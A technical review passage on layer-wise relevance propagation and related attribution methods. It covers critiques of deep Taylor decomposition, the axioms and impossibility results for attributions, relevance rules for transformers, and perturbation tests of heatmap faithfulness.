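| Go straight to the nearest root | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |

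None of these roots has a negative coordinate, so the permitted range can't be used to choose between them. Montavon and colleagues also require a heatmap to be "consistent", meaning that it conserves relevance and has no negative values. This requirement excludes LRP-0 here but not the w² rule. They acknowledge that it amounts to assuming there is no contradictory evidence in the model, but the digit maps described earlier were useful partly because they showed evidence against an answer. Like conservation alone, consistency doesn't guarantee a sensible map, since giving the whole score to the first pixel would satisfy it.

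Further down the network, a unit's relevance no longer equals its activation. Montavon and colleagues write it as Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, where cⱼ summarises the effect of the layers above, and treat cⱼ as approximately constant because it should depend only weakly on the activations. A constant factor cancels out of the derivation, so the z+ rule can be repeated layer after layer. In the two-input network, the z+ rule gives the whole score to h₁, so the factor for h₁ is f/h₁. This factor varies considerably, from 1 at (2, 0) to 5/3 at (2, 1) and 2 at (1, 1).

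The theory doesn't cover positive biases either. The large image networks CaffeNet and GoogleNet have them, so Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra unit that receives a share of the relevance.

Montavon and colleagues compared their deep Taylor method with LRP, largely by how the maps looked, and the results were mixed. Deep Taylor maps looked similar across networks, while LRP needed different parameters for different networks. But the LRP maps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason to future work.

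### Where do the root points fall?

Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer, which was supposed to make root points easier to find, can't enlarge the area in which they may lie. A unit's relevance depends on all the layers above it, so the relevance function has kinks wherever those layers do. A root for a given layer must therefore lie in the same linear region of the network from that layer up as the actual activations.

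They then ask what the method computes if every root does obey this. Suppose first that the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly. The expansions then reduce to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root, plus any relevance remaining at the root. With a root at zero, where no relevance remains, this is gradient × input. Using a fixed root for each region is reasonable because it requires only one search per region, but it brings back the noisy gradient that the method was meant to avoid.

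Roots that move with the input cause a different problem, because each expansion uses the slope of the relevance computed just above it, and this slope depends on how the root moves. Suppose an active unit a = x₁ + x₂ passes its value straight to the output, and a = 3. Its root could be fixed at ã = 1 or computed as ã = 2a − 5, which is also 1. The unit's relevance, a − ã, is 2 either way. But with the fixed root it equals a − 1 and rises with a, while with the moving root it equals 5 − a and falls. The moving root therefore reverses the sign that the expansion in the layer below gives every input.

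The unit's value is not zero at ã = 1, so requiring a true root would rule out this trick. Sixt and Landgraf allow such points because Taylor's theorem does, and the original method only recommends a zero. Even true roots leave a lot of freedom, as the three for h₂ show. Sixt and Landgraf's proof covers networks of any depth. They conclude that the right choice of roots could justify any heatmap, and that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

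Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but they wouldn't fix the method, because each layer's expansion would then add another order of derivative. A network with n layers would involve derivatives of order n, and nobody knows how these long chains of derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the roots fall in practice. They built a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and non-positive biases, fed it 1,000 random inputs, and computed the root points that four rules imply. A root in the same region as the input must have the same gradient as the input. The theory requires this of all roots, but only 38.7% of those for LRP-γ with γ = 1 met the condition, and LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also scored below 100%. For 13.85% of the LRP-γ roots, the network output was exactly the same as for the original input, so the difference between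 root and input can't explain the output.

Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for being in the same region, so the true share may be even lower. Sixt and Landgraf wanted only a counterexample, and a tiny, untrained network was enough for that, but it doesn't show how much the misplaced roots distort heatmaps of trained networks.

### Can tests make up for a weak derivation?

LRP's developers could reasonably answer that the theory helps people design rules, and that people then use tests to decide which rules are good. Their later work fits this description. The composite recipes in the previous section did not come from a single derivation, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues judged them by measurement. In their 2019 overview, as Sixt and Landgraf quote it, Montavon, Binder and colleagues tell users to inspect the properties of the network's layers and to ask people what kind of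 explanation they find most understandable.

This answers part of the critique. A rule can be useful even if its derivation is faulty, and Sixt and Landgraf's propositions don't show that any particular heatmap is wrong. But it means giving up the claim that the theory makes the heatmaps reliable. Sixt and Landgraf quote an example of that claim from a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, which credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". If nearly any map has a derivation, having one is very little evidence for the z+ rule. The case for a rule then rests on tests of faithfulness, and asking users what they find understandable doesn't test faithfulness.

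### Starting from axioms

The alternative is to write down properties that every attribution method should have and see which methods are left. Sundararajan and colleagues used four to narrow the field:

- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline.
- *Dummy*: an input that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
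- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.

LRP and DeepLIFT fail the last of these, as the next section shows with an example. According to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, the only methods that satisfy all four are path methods, which add up the gradient along some path from the baseline to the input. (The theorem also covers averages over several paths.)

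To choose a path, Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry condition, which says that two inputs should get the same credit if they play the same role in the function and have the same values. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, the only single path that guarantees this. On any other path, one input changes ahead of another for a while, and a function that treats the two alike but changes only during that stretch will give them unequal credit.

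Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem. They treat inputs as players in a game, where v(S) is the payoff when only the players in S are present. The axioms are completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sketches why only one formula satisfies them. The argument starts with games that pay 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, and symmetry and completeness split the 1 equally among the members. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its Shapley values too.

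Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness theorem. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each have one, but the two methods can disagree, so the theorems don't settle what a heatmap should show. For the two-input network at (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2, 3), the same as LRP-0. The Shapley value gives (2.5, 2.5), because the network outputs 2 with either input alone and 5 with both.

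The axioms also don't determine the baseline. As with DeepLIFT, moving it to (0, 1) in the same example changes the map from (2, 3) to (3, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the map. For images, both a black picture and pure noise satisfy the recommendation. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black partly because it may show edges more cleanly, so their choice rests partly on how plausible the map looks.

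Shapley values leave open what it means for an input to be absent. One can replace the input with a reference value, or average over the values it tends to take given the inputs that are present. The two methods agree in general only if the inputs are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

Sixt and Landgraf cite *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) as having found flaws even in the reasoning behind integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later offered several sets of axioms that single out the method. These axioms make it a less arbitrary choice among path methods, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

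### What complete and linear methods can't tell you

Satisfying axioms also has a drawback. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that attributions from complete and linear methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model's output would change if one feature changed somewhat. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A user might want to know, for example, whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of getting a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

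Their version of completeness requires the attributions to sum to f(x) minus the average score over the baseline, which can be one input or a distribution. Under their version of linearity, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the same attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The problem already appears in models with a single feature. If x = 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness alone forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0).

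| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(x) = 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2x | 0 | +2 |
| f(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | −2 |

All three attributions are 0, but raising x would leave the first model's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's. A user who sees only the 0 can't tell which of these would happen. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature's own function.

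The theorem shows that this can happen for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, provided that the class of models is rich enough to behave one way near x and another way further off, as ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are. If someone uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, the guaranteed probabilities of being right when each one is true add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

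*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises this as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. That is looser than the theorem, which concerns what users can infer from methods that satisfy both conditions. The theorem doesn't make the attributions false, and a map from integrated gradients still correctly divides the difference between two scores. But it does show that knowing what a score consists of can reveal little about what would change it, a distinction drawn in the first section. The plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, reliably detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes.

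A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the problem is this severe in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read heatmaps by region.

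They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times with suitably altered inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its own impossibility result, which arises even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. In response, it proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Does the theorem apply to LRP?

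Bilodeau and colleagues use SHAP and integrated gradients as their examples, so one has to check LRP's rules against their definitions. LRP has no baseline, and its conservation property makes the relevance scores sum to f(x) rather than to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline input. The two totals can be equal only if f(x′) is zero. The natural case is a ReLU network without biases, where an all-zero baseline always gives a zero score.

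The function f = x₁ − x₂, which equals 2 at the input (3, 1), is a useful check for linearity. In the function x₁ alone, x₁ has a relevance of 3, so a linear method must also give it a relevance of 3 in f. LRP-0 gives (3, −1), as required, but the z+ rule gives (2, 0), and the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives (4, −2).

| Rule | Complete, without biases and with a zero baseline | Linear |
|---|---|---|
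| LRP-0 | yes | yes |
| LRP-γ, γ > 0 | yes | no |
| z+ rule | yes, if the score is positive | no |
| αβ rule, β > 0 | not always | no |
| LRP-ε | no | no |

Only LRP-0 meets both conditions, and only in networks without biases. Those networks are not rich enough for the theorem because doubling their input always doubles their output. This excludes models like the last two in the earlier table, which need a bias to bend at x = 0.5. With biases, LRP-0 is still linear on ReLU networks because it equals gradient × input, but it is no longer complete. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any of these LRP rules or the composites that mix them.

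LRP maps aren't a safe guide to what would happen if an input changed. In f = x₁ − x₂, the z+ rule gives x₂ a relevance of zero, although every increase in x₂ lowers the score. LRP-0 is a better guide for ReLU networks, because dividing a pixel's relevance by its nonzero value recovers the gradient, including all its noise.

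## How is relevance propagated through a transformer?

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that the rules described so far do not cover. A transformer represents each token (a word fragment or a patch of an image) as a vector, and its attention layers combine information from different tokens. An attention layer uses linear layers to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The attention score of token j for token i is the dot product of j's query and i's key, divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores of token j into attention weights Aⱼᵢ, which are positive and sum to 1, and the output for token j is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ. Layer normalisation keeps each vector at a steady scale by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Between attention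 layers, each token's vector passes through a small fully connected network, the MLP.

### Where the earlier rules break down

LRP's proportional rules assume that a unit adds up activations multiplied by fixed weights, but in attention the weights Aⱼᵢ are activations that the network computes from the input. The product y = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, shows the difficulty. Treating either factor as the fixed weight assigns the whole output of 6 to the other factor. Gradient × input assigns 6 to each factor, so the total relevance is 12, twice the output.

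Layer normalisation has the opposite problem, in that gradient × input lets almost no relevance through. The layer divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries, which doubles when every entry doubles, so the output hardly changes. Summed over the entries, gradient × input equals the output's rate of change under this scaling, which is therefore close to zero. If v is the variance of the entries and e is the small constant that the layer adds to avoid dividing by zero, the fraction of relevance that gets through is e/(v + e). With v = 1 and e = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth.

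Propagating relevance through the softmax is difficult because its output isn't zero when its inputs are. Given N scores of zero, it returns 1/N for each. Some early versions of LRP for transformers still passed all the relevance back to the scores. A score of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step divided by that zero (plus a tiny stabiliser). *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows a text for which two such methods produced relevance values of around ±10¹⁵. Another early paper, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP only to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and didn't propagate relevance back to the input.

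### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed treating the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the values as its inputs, and the ordinary rule applies. If p numbers the entries of a vector, the relevance of a value is

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Conservative propagation, or CP-LRP, also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, so the layer only subtracts the mean and rescales by a fixed factor. The method is called conservative because relevance no longer doubles or vanishes at these layers. It is easy to program because gradient × input gives the heatmap once the software treats the attention weights, the standard deviations and the ratio of output to input at each activation function as constants.

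The drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Suppose the word "year" in a question makes the network attend to a date in the text. CP-LRP can assign relevance to the date through its value vector, but it assigns none to "year" for directing attention there.

### Splitting relevance between the factors

Achtibat and colleagues regard that omission as a loss of faithfulness. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a product equally among its factors, so each of two factors gets half. One argument for this comes from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero: a product is zero if any factor is missing, so the factors play symmetric roles. Combined with LRP-ε for the sum over tokens, this gives

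R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

The relevance of Vᵢₚ has the same form, except that the sum runs over j. The attention weights now hold relevance, and it has to pass back through the softmax to the scores. For one token's scores zᵢ and weights Aᵢ, a first-order expansion around the actual scores gives

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

This is the same as applying gradient × input to the softmax alone. Finally, because each score is the product of a query and a key, its relevance is again split equally between them.

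A small example shows how the two methods differ. One token attends to two others, with attention scores of 1.10 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the relevance to divide.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

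If both scores were 0, the weights would be equal and the output would be 6. The first token's high score therefore lowers the output by shifting attention to the smaller value. AttnLRP records this effect as negative relevance, but CP-LRP cannot show it. However, AttnLRP passes on only 2.09 of the 5 units. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias in the softmax, arguing that a function with a non-zero output at zero behaves as if it had a bias.

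The softmax rule and the constant treatment of layer normalisation both come from deep Taylor decomposition, but with different reference points. The softmax is expanded around the actual input, while layer normalisation is expanded around zero because using the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance. Several rules are again consistent with the theory, and the choice between them depends on how well each performs.

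### How well AttnLRP does

Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input with a neutral value, once starting from the parts ranked highest in a map and once from those ranked lowest. Each score below is the area between the two curves of the network's output, so higher is better. ViT-B-16 is an image transformer, and LLaMA 2-7b is a language model. Gradient-weighted attention rollout is an alternative method that multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

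| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but its treatment of attention explains little of its lead on images. AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the linear layers of the image model, and when Achtibat and colleagues gave CP-LRP the same rule, CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. They kept LRP-ε for text because they found that noisy gradients affect the maps of image transformers but not those of language models. The text comparisons are therefore the better test of the attention rules, and AttnLRP leads CP-LRP substantially in them.

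Achtibat and colleagues also tested question answering on passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset, where people have marked the answer in the text. On Mixtral 8x7b, the top-ranked token fell inside the answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. They suggest that the gap is larger on Mixtral because that model has extra softmax functions and products outside its attention layers. They call this test a measure of plausibility, since a network may rely on more than the answer itself. On Mixtral, explanations from AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and records the effect, overlapped more closely with the marked answers than AttnLRP's did (0.83 against 0.72).

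### One function, two maps

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of each product makes the heatmap depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4.

1. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. The map is (6, 6, 12).
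2. A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12 to x₁ and 12 to the product x₂x₃. The map is (12, 6, 6).

The two networks return the same output for every input. Implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients, therefore requires them to have the same heatmap, but under AttnLRP's rule their heatmaps differ. The equal split gives (8, 8, 8) if the network multiplies all three numbers in one step. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (8, 8, 8) for either grouping.

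The problem is older than transformers. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown it for LRP and DeepLIFT with networks that differ only in how they arrange their ReLUs. For example, these two functions are equal everywhere:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), f and g both return 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. LRP gives the same two maps if it leaves the biases out of its denominators. If it includes them, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both, because on ReLU networks it equals gradient × input, and the gradient depends only on the function. Other rules can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. For example, the z+ rule gives x₂ no relevance if a network computes x₁ directly, but gives it a share if the network computes x₁ as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂.

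To test whether the order of multiplication affects AttnLRP maps in a trained network, You and colleagues built two attention networks without a softmax. One computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values. With the same weights, the two networks gave identical outputs and classified 85% of small images of handwritten digits correctly. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical maps for both.

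A standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment shows that AttnLRP's maps can depend on an arbitrary choice, but not how often this happens in the networks people use. You and colleagues suggest removing the ambiguity by assigning one rule to a whole block of attention operations, just as merging batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer removes a similar ambiguity.

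### Comparing the maps with leave-one-out scores

You and colleagues then tested which method better predicts the effect of masking a single token. They trained BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, to classify sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated these leave-one-out scores with the heatmaps. They also removed tokens cumulatively in the order of their relevance in each heatmap, as in the insertion and deletion tests of the next section. The "removal" columns give the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, and higher values are better.

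| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with the leave-one-out scores, while AttnLRP does slightly better on cumulative removal. You et al. present this as the general pattern, but on IMDB the correlations are almost equal and CP-LRP also does better on removal.

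They blame the softmax rule for AttnLRP's low correlation on SST. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the actual scores, which can poorly predict the effect of a change as large as losing a token. When they switched off the rule in only some layers, the correlation improved most in the middle and later layers. This supports their explanation for BERT, but switching off the rule also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half of it, which could also explain the improvement.

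Leave-one-out scores are also a questionable standard for judging a decomposition. In the three-factor example, setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 24. These scores sum to 72, so they can't match any map whose relevance values sum to the output of 24. Using correlation to compare them removes part of this difficulty because correlation ignores scale, but it doesn't settle how to divide the credit when inputs work together. Leave-one-out can also give too little credit to inputs that duplicate each other. If a review condemns a film in two sentences, removing either one may change the output very little, so both get scores near zero.

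The last row of the table suggests that this matters in practice. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gave a removal result of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. IMDB reviews are long and probably repetitive. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores on IMDB may be as much evidence against the scores as against the heatmap.

### What decomposition methods leave out

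*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares CP-LRP and AttnLRP with a third method, ALTI-Logit. All three start from the logit of the predicted word and divide it into parts. ALTI-Logit follows the residual connections, which add the output of every attention layer and MLP to a running vector for each token. Because this vector is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each layer.

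ALTI-Logit traces the parts of the logit that come from attention back to the input tokens, treating attention weights and standard deviations as constants, as CP-LRP does. It doesn't trace the parts that come from the MLPs. The token contributions therefore add up to the logit only when a separate amount for each MLP is included, so the heatmap leaves out some of the score. CP-LRP and AttnLRP propagate relevance through the MLPs and can also assign it to single units.

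Arras and colleagues point out that these methods rely on simplifying assumptions, such as constant attention weights, to decompose the output. Gradients need no such assumptions, but they measure sensitivity instead of decomposing the output. To compare the methods, they use sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. They explain the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, for example "like" and "likes", and measure how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject. Explaining the difference helps because a map for "likes" alone would also mark whatever makes that verb likely in either form. However, the test assumes that a network that chooses the right form relied on the subject.

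### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new type of layer has so far needed its own rule and often its own code. Achtibat and colleagues' software, for example, needs a modified copy of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to elementary operations such as adding, multiplying and reshaping. Deep learning libraries already record these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP runs backwards through the same graph.

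The main obstacle is that the graph doesn't store every value LRP needs. The gradient of a + b with respect to a is 1, whatever a and b are, so the library doesn't store either value. LRP needs both to divide the sum's relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then calculates the division and applies it to the steps it has already passed.

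With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP could handle 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language, image and speech transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. This coverage doesn't show that the rules are good, however. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values |a| and |b|. Bach and colleagues used the same division to show that conservation isn't enough, because it gives a number that lowered the sum credit for raising it. Every residual connection in a transformer is an addition, so the choice of rule could affect the signs throughout a heatmap.

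In tests that remove image regions, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on the convolutional network VGG16, against 1.69 for the LRP rules in the Zennit library. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. This score isn't comparable with the 6.19 that Achtibat and colleagues reported for the same type of network, because they used a different removal procedure. For the ViT-B-16 test, Lee and Millan Arias used LRP-γ in the linear layers and skipped the softmax, yet DynamicLRP still matched AttnLRP. The softmax rule therefore seems to add little on image transformers, which fits the earlier result for CP-LRP with LRP-γ.

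### Relevance for internal components

LRP assigns relevance to every unit between the output and the input, so it can also help locate the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they identified a unit in layer 17 that responds to texts about cold. When they switched this unit off and amplified another, found with a prompt about sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the two units influenced the answer, but it is a single demonstration with hand-picked units.

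A more systematic check compares relevance with the effects of many interventions. Activation patching runs a network on one prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its activation on a second prompt, and records how the output changes. This needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP:

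estimated effect = (patched activation − original activation) · ρ

Here ρ is the component's relevance divided by its activation. For a component with many units, RelP sums the products over all of them. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Bob and Alice went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", with the names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They measured the change in the difference between the two names' logits. The table gives each method's correlation with the effects measured by activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the vector that the residual connections build up.

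| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP had a higher correlation than the gradient in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three kinds of component. The difference was most striking for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where RelP's correlation was 0.96 and the gradient's was 0.01. On Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, RelP still did better than the gradient, but its correlations fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. All the prompts came from a few templates for one simple task.

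These results are good evidence for some of LRP's rules for transformers, but not for the rules on which CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 in the linear layers and no special rule for attention, so the ordinary gradient passed through the softmax and both factors of each attention product. They changed the treatment of layer normalisation, activation functions and, in models that have them, multiplicative gates. Holding the standard deviation constant in layer normalisation appears to be worthwhile whichever attention rule one prefers.

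RelP was also used to search for the features that the small model Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of features it found accounted for about as much of the model's behaviour as those found by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps along its path.

### An application to single cells

Biologists now train transformers on the gene activity of single cells, and LRP can show which genes a prediction relied on. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied two families of such models in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Cell2Sentence adapts ordinary language models and represents a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. The scGPT models combine each gene's name and activity in one vector. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each model to recognise cell types, then used LRP to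 trace the classifier's logit back to the genes.

Biologists already know marker genes that distinguish many cell types. In both families, LRP ranked these markers far higher than chance or a ranking by gene activity did. For blood cell subtypes, the markers also ranked higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The Cell2Sentence model built on Gemma2-2B gave the strongest marker rankings for blood subtypes, but did slightly worse than the versions built on Pythia for broad cell types.

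A follow-up analysis looked at pairs of closely related subtypes that share two markers. It separated the shared markers' individual relevance from their relevance in combination with other genes. Individually, they did almost nothing to distinguish the subtypes, and nearly all their relevance came from the combinations. A heatmap has to divide such joint effects among individual genes, much as the rules for products have to divide 24 among three factors.

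In the maps, relevance was highest for the first genes in the list and declined steadily after that, a pattern that was strongest in the Gemma2-2B version. Cell2Sentence lists genes from most to least active, so the early genes may well be the most informative, but a language model might also weight them more heavily just because they come first. The heatmap alone can't separate these two explanations.

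## Does removing the highlighted regions change the prediction?

If a network relied on the regions that a heatmap ranks highest, destroying those regions should lower its score faster than destroying others. Several comparisons in earlier sections, including those that favoured AttnLRP, used a version of this test. It requires only the network's output on altered inputs, not a true heatmap for comparison. LRP's developers first tried it on handwritten digits in the paper that introduced LRP, and then adapted it to photographs.

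### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues used a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with 99.2% accuracy. They coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. Pixels in photographs have no such natural opposite, and a replacement such as a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road or the fur of a koala.

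They flipped pixels under three conditions:

- *Highest relevance first.* The score for the correct digit fell sharply.
- *Relevance closest to zero first.* The score fell only very slowly.
- *Most negative relevance first, in the map for a wrong digit.* For images of a "3", they computed the map for "8" and flipped the pixels that counted most against "8". The score for "3" fell sharply, and partway through, the network took the images for an "8". Turning a "4" into a "9" worked less well, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

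The second condition is the control, which tests whether the sharp fall in the first condition would happen whichever pixels were flipped.

Bach and colleagues deliberately did not judge the maps by how well they matched the digit's outline. When they flipped only high-relevance pixels outside the strokes, the prediction score still fell fast, and a "3" turned into an "8". The network therefore relied on those blank pixels, but a comparison with the outline would have counted them as errors.

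They acknowledge that using digits gives their method a "mild bias", because networks learn digits well and may recognise them much as people do. Flipping pixels also favours their maps, which they made with LRP-0. On a ReLU network, LRP-0 equals gradient × input. Flipping changes a pixel from x to −x, so to a first approximation the logit changes by −2x times the gradient, which is −2 times the pixel's relevance. Flipping the most relevant pixels should therefore lower the logit most, at least when they are flipped one at a time. The result is still informative, because the gradient changes as more pixels flip and the ranking could have stopped predicting which flips lower the logit most.

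### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues generalised the test to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their values in the heatmap.
2. Record the network's score for the intact image.
3. Replace the pixels of the highest-ranked region with random values and record the new score.
4. Do the same to the next region, leaving the earlier ones destroyed, and continue for L steps.
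5. Average the falls in the score over all steps and all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. A larger AOPC means the heatmap ranked regions the network needed near the top. The table shows an invented example with one image and three steps.

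| Regions destroyed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Score, random order | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.125 |

In the heatmap's order, the falls from the starting score are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Their sum, 1.4, divided by 4 gives an AOPC of 0.35. Early falls count for more than late ones. If the score had stayed at 0.9 for two steps and then dropped to 0.3, the AOPC would have been 0.15. The random order is the baseline, because destroying almost any part of an image tends to lower the score somewhat.

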